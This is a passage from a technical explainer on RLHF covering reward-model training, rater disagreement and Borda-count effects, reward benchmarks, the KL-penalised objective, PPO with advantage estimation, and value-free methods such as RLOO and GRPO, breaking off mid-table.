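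A ranking of nine responses produces 36 comparisons, and each response appears in eight of them. When the researchers shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, each response could cause eight separate updates, which is much like training on the same example eight times. The reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. It learned the particular responses it had seen and became worse at judging new ones.

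"Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback" groups all the comparisons from one prompt and makes one update from their average loss. For a prompt with nine responses, the network processes each response once, and software reuses the nine scores to calculate the gaps between all 36 pairs. This used less computing power and made the reward model better at predicting choices it had not trained on. Averaging also prevents a prompt with 36 comparisons from counting six times as much as a prompt with six.

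Reward models have usually been trained with a single pass through the comparisons, but Malik and colleagues found that a second pass sometimes helped. Eight of their eighteen best reward models were trained with two passes.

Training a reward model doesn't determine the level of its scores, because the loss depends only on the gaps between them. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 fit the data exactly as well as 1.2 and 0.2. Developers need to fix the level for reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues shifted all the scores so that the example responses written by raters averaged 0. If those examples had averaged 3.4, the researchers would have subtracted 3.4 from every score. A positive score then means that a response scored above the average for the human examples. Christiano and colleagues also rescaled the scores to have a constant spread.

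Centring does not make scores comparable between prompts. Raters never choose between an explanation of the sky and a poem about a frog, so the scores would fit the training data equally well if every frog poem scored 10 points higher. A score of 2 for the poem and 1 for the explanation is therefore no evidence that the poem is better.

### How accurate can a reward model be?

A reward model predicts a comparison correctly when it gives the higher score to the response that the rater preferred. To measure how often this happens, Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by raters in the training groups and 69.6% of choices by raters in the group left out. The small drop suggests that most of what the models learned also applied to other raters, at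 least those OpenAI hired and instructed in the same way.

An accuracy of 72.4% is better than it sounds, because the raters agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time. When two people disagree about a pair, no prediction can match both. We can calculate how much this limits accuracy if we assume that raters choose independently and that, for any given pair, they all have the same probability of choosing the first response.

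Let *q* be the probability that a rater picks the more popular response in a pair, and let *m* = 2*q* − 1 be its lead over the other. The earlier formula for how often two raters agree then becomes:

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = \frac{1 + m^2}{2}$$

For this to average 0.726 over all pairs, *m*² must average 0.452. The best possible predictor always picks the more popular response, so its accuracy is the average of *q*, or (1 + average *m*)/2. The average of *m* cannot exceed the square root of 0.452, which is 0.672. It also cannot be lower than 0.452, because squaring a number between 0 and 1 never makes it larger. This gives:

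$$\frac{1 + 0.452}{2} \approx 0.73 \;\le\; \text{best possible accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{1 + 0.672}{2} \approx 0.84$$

The upper limit applies if raters split 84 to 16 on every pair, and the lower limit if they are unanimous about 45% of pairs and choose at random on the rest. InstructGPT's reward models could therefore have been almost as accurate as possible or about 11 percentage points short. Judgements from several raters on each pair would help settle this, but OpenAI had only one judgement for most pairs.

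Low accuracy can also come from the reward model itself. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten models on a public set of Anthropic's comparisons and measured their performance with ROC-AUC, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. All ten scored below 0.74 with only text as input. Adding four simple measurements, such as the length of the response and whether it was a refusal, raised the best score to 0.84. All four can be computed from the text, so a better text-only model could in principle have learned them.

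The calculation above also assumes that raters differ only by chance. If some consistently prefer short answers and others prefer long ones, a predictor given each rater's identity could exceed the 84% limit, but the standard reward model isn't given this information.

### When raters want different things

Suppose 60% of raters prefer a short explanation of the sky and 40% prefer a long one. The loss is lowest when the model predicts exactly this split, which requires a score gap of:

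$$\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41$$

The short explanation gets the higher score for every user. A gap of 0.41 could mean that all the raters are nearly indifferent, or that 60% strongly prefer the short explanation and 40% strongly prefer the other. The reward model gives the same scores in both cases, so training on them rewards the policy equally for keeping its explanations short for every user.

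*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls the missing information "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but is not part of the reward model's input. Examples include the rater's identity and, if a developer mixes comparisons made under different guidelines, the instruction the rater was following.

When raters' preferences depend on hidden context, meaning information missing from the training data, the Bradley-Terry model provably ranks responses by a voting rule called the Borda count. A response's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to another response, averaged over the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, a reward model that can give any response any score, and comparisons spread evenly over all pairs.

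The reason follows from the update rule above. Training stops changing a response's score when the differences between *t* and *p* cancel out over all its comparisons, so its predicted number of wins equals its actual number. A response with a higher score has more predicted wins, so it must have more actual wins as well. (In the proof, a small penalty on extreme scores keeps them finite without changing the order.)

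With two responses, the Borda count simply picks the majority's choice. With three, it may not. Suppose 60 raters prefer a short explanation to a medium one and a medium one to a long one. The other 40 like the medium one best, then the long one, and the short one least:

| Response | Preferred to short | Preferred to medium | Preferred to long | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
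| Medium | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Long | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A majority prefers the short explanation to each of the others, but the medium one has the highest Borda count. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these figures gives the medium explanation a score about 0.31 higher than the short one. The model predicts that 58% of raters prefer the medium explanation to the short one, but only 40% do. If the developers had left out the long explanation, the short one would have ranked first. The ranking therefore depends partly on which responses the developers include.

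The Borda count can also reward dishonesty. If the 60 raters falsely claimed to prefer the long explanation to the medium one, the medium one's Borda count would fall to 40% and the long one's would rise to 50%. Their favourite, the short explanation, would then win with 60%. Researchers in social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision, have long recognised that the Borda count gives voters this incentive. The paper treats it as a theoretical concern for RLHF and does not report any raters voting this way. To do so effectively, raters would also need some idea of how others were voting.

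Comparisons also leave out how much the outcome matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college, whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so RLHF trains the chatbot to mention it less. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to the 20% of students who need it and −1 point to each of the others, whose time it wastes. On average, mentioning the grant is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points per student, but 80% of students would prefer an answer that leaves it out.

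The same paper proves that even with unlimited comparisons, no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit, because a choice looks the same whether the person cares a little or a lot. However, the Bradley-Terry model generally does rank responses by average benefit if individual departures from the average follow the same pattern for every response, as ordinary random errors might. Giving less weight to intense preferences is also sometimes desirable, since a policy that catered to the people with the most extreme views could be dangerous.

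Developers therefore have to decide what the score should represent before they can judge its accuracy. Liu, Shi and Sun list four options: an average over everyone, a separate score for each group, a personal score, and a compromise that works across groups. The choice depends partly on what is fair, which more data will not settle.

### Scores that allow for disagreement

To make disagreement visible, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each response a distribution of possible scores instead of a single number. In one version, the model outputs an average and a spread (standard deviation). A developer can then penalise responses that divide people by using a cautious score, such as the value that a response has only a 1% chance of falling below. If one response has an average of 1.5 and a spread of 1.0, and another has an average of 1.0 and a spread of 0.2, their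 cautious scores are about −0.8 and 0.5. The less divisive response therefore scores higher despite its lower average.

They tested this on a public Anthropic dataset. Half of its comparisons show which response raters found more helpful and half show which they found less harmful, and the reward models were not told which was which. The test used jailbreaks, prompts that try to trick a model into a harmful response, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful response above a safe one:

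| Reward model | Comparisons used | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, cautious score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distributional model did worse than the standard one until the researchers used its cautious score. With that score, its error rate on jailbreaks was roughly half the standard model's, but it lost two percentage points on helpfulness. The experiment tested only reward models and did not train a policy on their scores.

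Another approach adds information about the rater. The simplest version, which Liu, Shi and Sun describe, multiplies the score gap by a number β for each rater's reliability:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(r_A - r_B)\big)$$

When two responses' scores differ by 1, a careful rater with a β of 2 picks the higher-scoring one 88% of the time, and a careless rater with a β of 0.5 picks it 62% of the time. Varying β by rater helps with careless rating but not with differences in taste, because it still assumes one correct ranking and treats a person who consistently wants long explanations as unreliable. Personalised reward models let the weights on different features vary with what the developer knows about each person.

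A model of one person's preferences has few choices to learn from, and the two options in each choice usually differ in many ways. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. The reason is more likely to be Brown's small classes than its earlier place in the alphabet, but nothing in a standard Bradley-Terry model makes the first explanation more likely than the second. The paper's method uses a language model to find a small number of meaningful features, such as how emotional a film is, and describes in words what a person's choices imply about each. The person can then correct the description. In experiments on moral dilemmas and films, with about 450 people each, limiting the preference model to these features improved its predictions of choices it had not seen, and people's corrections improved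 them further. Chatbot responses look harder to describe this way, because the features captured only 6% of the variation between them, compared with about 14% to 17% for dilemmas, films and wines.

With a steerable reward model, developers don't have to train a new model for each person or purpose. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) presents one that receives a few example comparisons along with the response it has to score. If the examples all favour short answers, the scores shift towards short answers, with no change to the model's weights. Its accuracy on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can ignore distractions such as style, rose from 60.5% to 70.8% with more examples. Someone has to choose the examples, so the developer still has to decide whose preferences should count, but can change that decision without retraining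 the model.

### Testing reward models in 2025 and 2026

Developers can use benchmarks to test a reward model cheaply before they spend money training a policy on it. *RewardBench* (2024), the first widely used benchmark of this kind, consists of prompts with one better and one worse response, covering chat, reasoning and safety. Random guessing would pick the better response about half the time.

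Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, from 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which were previously unreleased messages from real users. For most prompts, the reward model has to score one good response above three bad ones, so guessing succeeds only 25% of the time. A model that scores the good response above any one bad response 90% of the time would score it above all three about 73% of the time, if its errors were independent. Existing reward models scored about 20 percentage points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original.

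One part of the benchmark uses questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score every correct answer above every incorrect one, and the gap between correct and incorrect answers should be larger than the differences among the correct ones. Otherwise, a policy could gain more reward by switching from "green" to "red" than by replacing a wrong answer with a correct one.

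A reward model with 8 billion parameters from the company Skywork had the highest overall score in the paper, 84.1%. Its weakest area was following precise instructions, such as answering without the letter *u*, where it scored 66.3%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model that the researchers prompted to judge the responses, scored 79.5% overall but beat the Skywork model on mathematics, 89.8% to 77.6%.

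Checking mathematics often takes several steps, but a standard reward model must produce its score without writing any of them down. A generative reward model is a language model that writes out an analysis of the responses before judging them. Developers can train a model to do this. *EnGRICH* (2026), for example, trains one with the help of critiques written by people.

A written verdict that one response beats another still has to become a number. *EnGRICH* has the model judge a policy's responses in pairs, ranks them as in a tournament, and converts each rank ρ among *K* responses into a reward:

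$$r = 1 - \frac{\rho - 1}{K - 1}$$

With eight responses, the best receives 1, the third receives 0.71 and the worst receives 0. Unlike Bradley-Terry scores, these rewards are always evenly spaced, so the top two responses differ by 0.14 whether they are almost identical or far apart in quality.

### Does a higher benchmark score mean a better policy?

How well a benchmark score predicts a reward model's usefulness depends on how the developer uses the model. The simplest use is best-of-*n* sampling, in which a policy writes several responses to a prompt and software keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Malik and colleagues tested this with 113 reward models, each scoring the same 16 responses per prompt. The selected responses' average results on tasks such as mathematics and coding had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' scores on the RewardBench 2 benchmark, where 1 would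 be perfect.

The results were different for reinforcement learning. The researchers trained the same policy with each of 17 reward models, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm in the classic RLHF recipe. The policy's average score on nine tasks was 54.1 before this training. Very weak reward models barely improved it, but reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark all raised it to around 60. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped, because they came from a different starting model than the policy or had been trained on different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the training recipe of a benchmark's top reward model and apply it to their own starting model, rather than download the top model itself.

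Other studies also find a loose connection between benchmark scores and results after RLHF. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among top reward models, a higher score on the original RewardBench was associated with worse results after RLHF. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared reward models with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters and calls the same benchmark a useful proxy that does not always predict the outcome. The largest reward model produced the best policy after the researchers adjusted for style, whereas the smallest encouraged longer responses. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow individual preferences. Its ranking of reward models has a correlation of 0.37 with the ranking of the policies they train using PPO, which is weak but higher than the 0.03 and 0.14 for two earlier benchmarks. Huo and colleagues, however, report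 a strong correlation between their six-quality test and the results of PPO.

Reward models that write out their reasoning can still have this problem. *R-Align* (2026) compares two generative reward models with similar benchmark accuracy, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, by using each to train the same policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs. With Qwen3-14B the policy kept improving on separate tests, but with RRM-32B its performance collapsed. *R-Align* proposes checking the reward model's reasoning as well as its verdict, since it can pick the right response for a bad reason.

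Part of the explanation is that accuracy counts every mistake equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some mistakes do a policy no harm and a few even help it. For instance, swapping the order of two terrible responses that the policy almost never writes should make little difference, but overrating a bad response that it writes often could do a lot of damage. Accuracy also ignores how far apart the scores are. Malik and colleagues point to work by Noam Razin and others showing that the variation in scores among a policy's own responses affects how well it learns. Even if a reward model ranked every response correctly, the policy could still learn slowly if the scores were almost identical.

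*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* therefore proposes measures of accuracy that give more weight to harmful mistakes. Across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, these measures usually predicted the trained policy's performance better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak. Developers can use a benchmark to rule out poor reward models, but to choose among the good ones they still have to train a policy with each and compare the responses.

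## How does the reward score change the model?

In the reinforcement learning step, developers adjust the policy so that its responses earn higher scores, while a penalty holds it close to the reference model. One objective combines the two:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's own responses *y* to the training prompts *x*. The second is the KL divergence of the policy π from the reference model, multiplied by a number β that the developers choose. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

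### What the KL penalty measures

KL divergence, short for Kullback-Leibler divergence, compares the probabilities that two models give to the same responses. For one prompt, it is:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

For each response, the formula takes the natural logarithm of how many times likelier the policy is to write it than the reference model is. It then averages these logarithms over the responses that the policy writes. The result, in units called nats, is zero if the two models agree completely and positive otherwise. Suppose the reference model gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each, and the policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1:

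$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37$$

With a β of 1, this change is worth making only if it raises the average score by more than 0.37.

Because the divergence is an average over the policy's responses, the penalty is small for dropping a bad response and large for adopting a very unusual one. If the policy drops a response that the reference model gives half the time, and keeps everything else in proportion, the divergence is only ln 2, or 0.69. If it always gives a response that the reference model gives once in a thousand times, the divergence is ln 1000, or 6.9.

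*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The first is that a reward model is accurate only for responses similar to those it learned from. For InstructGPT, most of these came from SFT models, so if the policy writes very differently, a high score may be a mistake. The penalty reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The second reason is that the penalty keeps responses varied. Without it, the best policy would always answer a given prompt with the single highest-scoring response.

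Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They either fixed β in advance or varied it during training to hold the divergence at a chosen value. Ouyang and colleagues fixed β at 0.02 for InstructGPT, so a divergence of 50 nats subtracts one point from the score.

### The best policy for a given set of scores

If we knew the score of every possible response, we could write down the policy that maximises the objective exactly. It takes each response's probability under the reference model, multiplies it by a factor that grows with the score, and rescales the results to sum to 1:

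$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)} \qquad\qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the reference model can give only three explanations of why the sky is blue. A vague one has a probability of 0.50 and a score of 0, a clear one has 0.49 and a score of 1, and an excellent one has 0.01 and a score of 2. The table shows each response's weight, meaning its reference probability times *e*<sup>*r*/β</sup>, and the probability that results:

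| Explanation | Reference probability | Score | Weight, β = 1 | Probability, β = 1 | Weight, β = 0.25 | Probability, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.50 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.26 | 0.500 | 0.01 |
| Clear | 0.49 | 1 | 1.332 | 0.70 | 26.753 | 0.47 |
| Excellent | 0.01 | 2 | 0.074 | 0.04 | 29.810 | 0.52 |
| Total (*Z*) | 1.00 | | 1.906 | 1.00 | 57.063 | 1.00 |

With a β of 1, the policy mostly gives the clear explanation. The excellent one gains the most in proportion, but it started out so rare that it still appears only 4% of the time. With the same scores, lowering β to 0.25 raises the excellent explanation's factor from *e*², about 7, to *e*⁸, about 3,000, and it becomes the most common response.

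To see why this policy is the best one, write the objective for a single prompt as one sum. The score *r* equals β times the logarithm of *e*<sup>*r*/β</sup>, so it can move inside the logarithm:

$$\sum_y \pi\Big[r - \beta\ln\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big] = -\beta\sum_y \pi\,\ln\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}}$$

The denominator on the right is the weight from the table, which equals *Z* times π\*. Substituting this gives:

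$$\beta\ln Z(x) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big)$$

*Z* depends only on the reference model and the scores, so changing the policy does not affect it. The policy's divergence from π\* is never negative and is zero only when the policy equals π\*, so π\* maximizes the objective.

With a β of 1, the best policy has an average score of 0.776 and a divergence of 0.131, so its objective is 0.776 − 0.131 = 0.645, which is also the logarithm of 1.906. Keeping the reference model unchanged gives a lower objective of 0.51. Always giving the excellent explanation earns the top score of 2 but has a divergence of 4.61, so its objective is −2.61.

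Dividing one response's probability by another's cancels *Z*, which shows what the policy responds to:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\; e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$$

The formula depends only on the gap between the two scores. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to every score for a prompt leaves the best policy unchanged. A reward model that scores all frog poems 10 points too high therefore doesn't change the best policy, though it can make that policy harder to reach in training. Doubling every score in the formula has the same effect as halving β, so a β of 0.02 may be a stronger or weaker penalty with one reward model than with another.

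Under the same formula, a modest majority among raters can lead to nearly uniform responses, even if the reward model predicts the raters' preferences correctly. If 60% of raters prefer a short explanation to a long one, a well-fitted reward model scores the short one 0.41 higher. If the reference model gives each explanation half the time, the best policy with a β of 1 gives the short one 60% of the time, matching the raters, but with a β of 0.1 it does so 98% of the time.

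With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, a one-point gap in reward between two responses multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-scoring one by *e*⁵⁰, a number with 22 digits. The exact optimum would therefore give nearly all its probability to the highest-scoring responses. A policy trained for a limited number of updates may end far from that optimum, so the length of training also affects how far the policy moves. DPO, a method that trains on comparisons without reinforcement learning, is derived from the formula for this same optimum.

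### Why training has to work from samples

Real prompts have far more than three possible responses. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ texts of just 20 tokens, and InstructGPT could write up to about 1,000 tokens, so nobody can score every possible response to calculate *Z*.

Estimating *Z* from a sample is also difficult. In the example with a β of 0.25, the excellent explanation accounts for more than half of *Z*, although the reference model writes it only 1% of the time. A sample of 20 responses would miss it 82% of the time, and the estimate would then typically be about half the true value. With real text, the responses that matter most are much rarer than one in a hundred. Even a correct value of *Z* would not give us a network that writes text with the right probabilities.

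Developers instead start with the policy they have and improve it in small steps. They can't simply trace the score back through the policy to see how each weight affected it, because the policy produces text by picking one token or another, and there is nothing halfway between two tokens. But the probability of picking a token does change smoothly with the weights. This makes it possible to calculate which way to move the weights θ:

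$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which a quantity rises fastest. The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own responses, so the developer can estimate it from a sample. For each sampled response, the developer finds the change in the weights that would make it more likely and multiplies that change by the response's score. Algorithms that work this way are called policy gradient methods.

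Raw scores make a noisy guide. Suppose the policy writes four responses to one prompt and they score 0.2, 0.8, 1.0 and 2.0. All four scores are positive, so the calculation pushes all four responses up, including the worst. Over enough samples the stronger pushes win out, because probabilities must sum to 1, but this takes a lot of samples. Subtracting the average score of 1.0 helps a great deal:

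| Score | Advantage | Effect on the response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.8 | Much less likely |
| 0.8 | −0.2 | Slightly less likely |
| 1.0 | 0 | No direct push |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | Much more likely |

The advantage of a response is its reward minus the expected reward. Subtracting a fixed expected reward reduces noise in the updates without biasing them, because pushing every response up in proportion to its probability has no effect on average. The algorithms below differ mainly in how they estimate the expected reward.

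### One step of PPO

The classic method uses proximal policy optimization (PPO). Schulman, Wolski and colleagues developed PPO at OpenAI and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017). InstructGPT provides an example of a training step for a language model.

In each batch, InstructGPT's policy generated 512 new responses to prompts from customers, and the reward model gave each response a single score. Over the whole run, the policy generated about 256,000 responses to some 31,000 prompts, or about eight responses per prompt, in about 500 batches.

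Next, software subtracts the KL penalty. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm splits into one term for each token:

$$\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Suppose the policy gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the reference model gives them 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6, and β is 0.1. The penalties are 0.022, 0 and 0.041. If the response scores 1.2, that score is added at the last token, so the three rewards are −0.022, 0 and 1.159. A token that the policy finds less likely than the reference model does would receive a small bonus instead. Averaged over the policy's responses, the total penalty per response equals β times the KL divergence, so there is no need to calculate the full sum over all texts.

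A fourth model, the value network, supplies the expectation by predicting from the prompt the total reward that the policy's response will earn. If it predicts 1.0, the average reward for responses to this prompt, the advantages are those in the table above. After each batch, training also adjusts the value network to reduce the squared difference between its predictions and the rewards that the responses earned. InstructGPT's value network began as a copy of the reward model, which already turned text into a single number.

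Sampling is slow, so PPO makes several updates from one batch. Ouyang and colleagues split each batch of 512 into eight groups of 64 and updated the policy after each group. By the second group, the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the responses. PPO keeps track of this with a ratio for every token:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

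The ratio starts at 1. If a token's probability has risen from 0.50 to 0.65 since the policy wrote the response, it is 1.3. PPO calculates the ratio times the advantage *A*, calculates it again with the ratio clipped to between 0.8 and 1.2, and uses the smaller result:

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\;\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A_t\big)$$

With an advantage of 1.0 and a ratio of 1.3, the two results are 1.3 and 1.2, and PPO uses 1.2. Raising the token's probability further would leave this number at 1.2, so the token stops contributing to the update. Taking the smaller result also means that the clip doesn't get in the way when a token has moved in the wrong direction:

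| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped | Clipped | PPO uses | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.30 | 1.20 | 1.20 | No further push up |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 | Continues to push up |
| −0.8 | 0.7 | −0.56 | −0.64 | −0.64 | No further push down |
| −0.8 | 1.3 | −1.04 | −0.96 | −1.04 | Continues to push down |

The clip removes the incentive to go past the limit, but doesn't strictly enforce the limit. The model uses the same weights for every token, so an update that raises one token's probability can also push another token's probability above 1.2 times its old value.

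Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the algorithm on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs per task. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with limits of 0.8 and 1.2, 0.76 with tighter limits and 0.70 with looser ones. Without a clip or penalty, the average was −0.39 because one task went very badly. They also tried replacing the clip with a KL penalty for moving away from the previous policy. They doubled the penalty's strength after an update that moved much too far and halved it after one that moved much too little. The best version with this penalty scored 0.74. The robots used tiny networks, so we can learn little about language models from the exact scores, although InstructGPT also used limits of 0.8 and 1.2. InstructGPT went through each batch only once, so the ratios had less room to drift than they do over PPO's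 usual several passes.

The clip in RLHF's objective limits how much the policy changes in a single batch. It acts on the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, which starts again from 1 with each batch, so small changes can add up. A token whose probability rose by 20% in every batch would go from 0.01 to 0.95 in 25 batches without passing the limit. The KL penalty compares the policy with the reference model, which never changes, so the penalty keeps growing as this drift continues.

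### From one score to many tokens

A response may contain hundreds of tokens, but the reward model gives it a single score at the end. That score doesn't show which words raised or lowered it. Many other uses of reinforcement learning discount later rewards, but RLHF usually does not, as Lambert explains in his textbook chapter *Training Overview*. With a discount of 1% per token, the first token of a 500-token response would be credited with less than 1% of the final score.

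The value network allows more precision because it makes a new prediction after every token. If a few words raise the prediction, they probably helped. Suppose the policy explains why the sky is blue with "Air molecules scatter sunlight and stuff, with blue light scattering most." The value network predicts 1.0 at the start, 1.6 after "sunlight" and 1.2 after "and stuff", and the finished response scores 2.0. If we ignore the KL penalty, the three parts changed the expected score by 0.6, −0.4 and 0.8, which add up to 1.0, the advantage of the whole response.

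PPO can use these changes directly, or it can credit each part with some of what came later. The usual method, generalised advantage estimation, counts later changes at a rate λ between 0 and 1:

$$A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here δ is the change at each point. The choice of λ can decide whether training encourages or discourages a phrase:

| Part of the response | Change (δ) | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0.95 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
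|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air molecules scatter sunlight | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.94 | 1.0 |
| and stuff, | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.36 | 0.4 |
| with blue light scattering most. | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

With λ at 0, "and stuff" becomes less likely, as a reader would hope. With λ at 1, it becomes more likely, because the response ended up better than the value network had predicted just before those words. A low λ gives more precise credit but relies on predictions that may be wrong, especially early in training. A high λ relies more on the score that the response actually received, which is a noisier signal for any one token. The noise tends to cancel out over many responses, since vague phrases should appear more often in responses that score badly. (The table treats each part as one step, whereas a real calculation has a step for every token.)

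### Keeping what pretraining taught

RLHF can make a policy worse at tasks that the raters' comparisons don't cover. After PPO, InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French to English. Ouyang and colleagues call this loss an "alignment tax", and reduced it by adding a third term to the objective:

$$\gamma\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\ln\pi(x)\big]$$

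The added term is ordinary pretraining on text from GPT-3's original dataset. For every response the policy wrote during reinforcement learning, it also trained on eight pieces of this text, about two million in all. The number γ, set at 27.8, controls how much the added term counts.

A stronger KL penalty worked less well than the pretraining term. When the researchers raised β, the policy's reward scores dropped significantly, and its results on two reading tests, DROP and SQuAD, never fully recovered. Using GPT-3 as the reference model gave similar results. With the pretraining term, they found a setting that reversed the losses on both tests and barely reduced the reward scores. One likely reason is that the KL penalty is calculated only on the policy's responses to customers' prompts, so it doesn't directly measure damage elsewhere, whereas pretraining text is much more varied.

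The version with the pretraining term did better than the one without it on all the affected tests. It even beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, but still did worse than GPT-3 on DROP, SQuAD and translation. Raters liked the two versions' responses about equally.

### Four models in memory

PPO needs four models at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value network. For the largest InstructGPT, the policy and the reference model had 175 billion parameters each, and the other two had 6 billion each.

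Training a model takes much more memory than running one. With common settings, a frozen model needs about 2 bytes per parameter, while a model in training needs about 16 because the software also stores the direction of the next update, a more precise copy of the weights and two running averages. If each of the four models had 7 billion parameters, the frozen reference and reward models would take 14 gigabytes each, and the policy and value network would take 112 each. The total is 252 gigabytes before counting the text, and the value network accounts for 44% of it.

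The step also takes time, because the policy has to write every response one token at a time before any learning happens. Liu, Shi and Sun attribute PPO's heavy use of compute to this repeated sampling, the policy updates and the value estimates.

Beside pretraining, though, the cost was small in 2022. Ouyang and colleagues give their figures in petaflop/s-days, where one is the work of a machine that does a thousand trillion calculations a second for a day:

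| Stage, for the 175-billion-parameter model | Petaflop/s-days | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining GPT-3 | 3,640 | 100% |
| SFT | 4.9 | 0.1% |
| PPO with the pretraining term | 60 | 1.6% |

Reinforcement learning used about twelve times as much compute as SFT, partly because it included training on extra pretraining text. The figures exclude the raters' wages. They are also a poor guide to current models because, as Lambert notes, developers have since scaled up reinforcement learning rapidly.

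### Doing without the value network

The value network takes up memory, needs its own training and can make inaccurate predictions. Several newer algorithms leave it out and calculate the expected score from the reward scores.

The simplest and oldest method is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. It multiplies the update for a whole response by the response's score minus a baseline, such as the average of recent scores. Lambert says in *Reinforcement Learning* that several projects have shown its promise for language models, where it is appealing because it needs less memory and a simpler calculation than PPO. However, an average over different prompts is a crude baseline. If the reward model scores every frog poem too high, even a bad one will score above the average and be treated as a success.

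REINFORCE leave-one-out, or RLOO, avoids this by sampling several responses to the same prompt. The baseline for each response is the average score of the others. For the response that scored 2.0 in the earlier example, the others average 0.67, so its advantage is 1.33. Leaving the response out of its own baseline keeps the estimate unbiased.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, also compares responses to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average from each score, divides by the group's standard deviation, and then uses the result in PPO's clipped formula:

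$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{sd}(r)}$$

For the same four responses, the standard deviation is 0.65, and the two methods give these advantages:

| Score | RLOO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1.07 | −1.23 |
| 0.8 | −0.27 | −0.31 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
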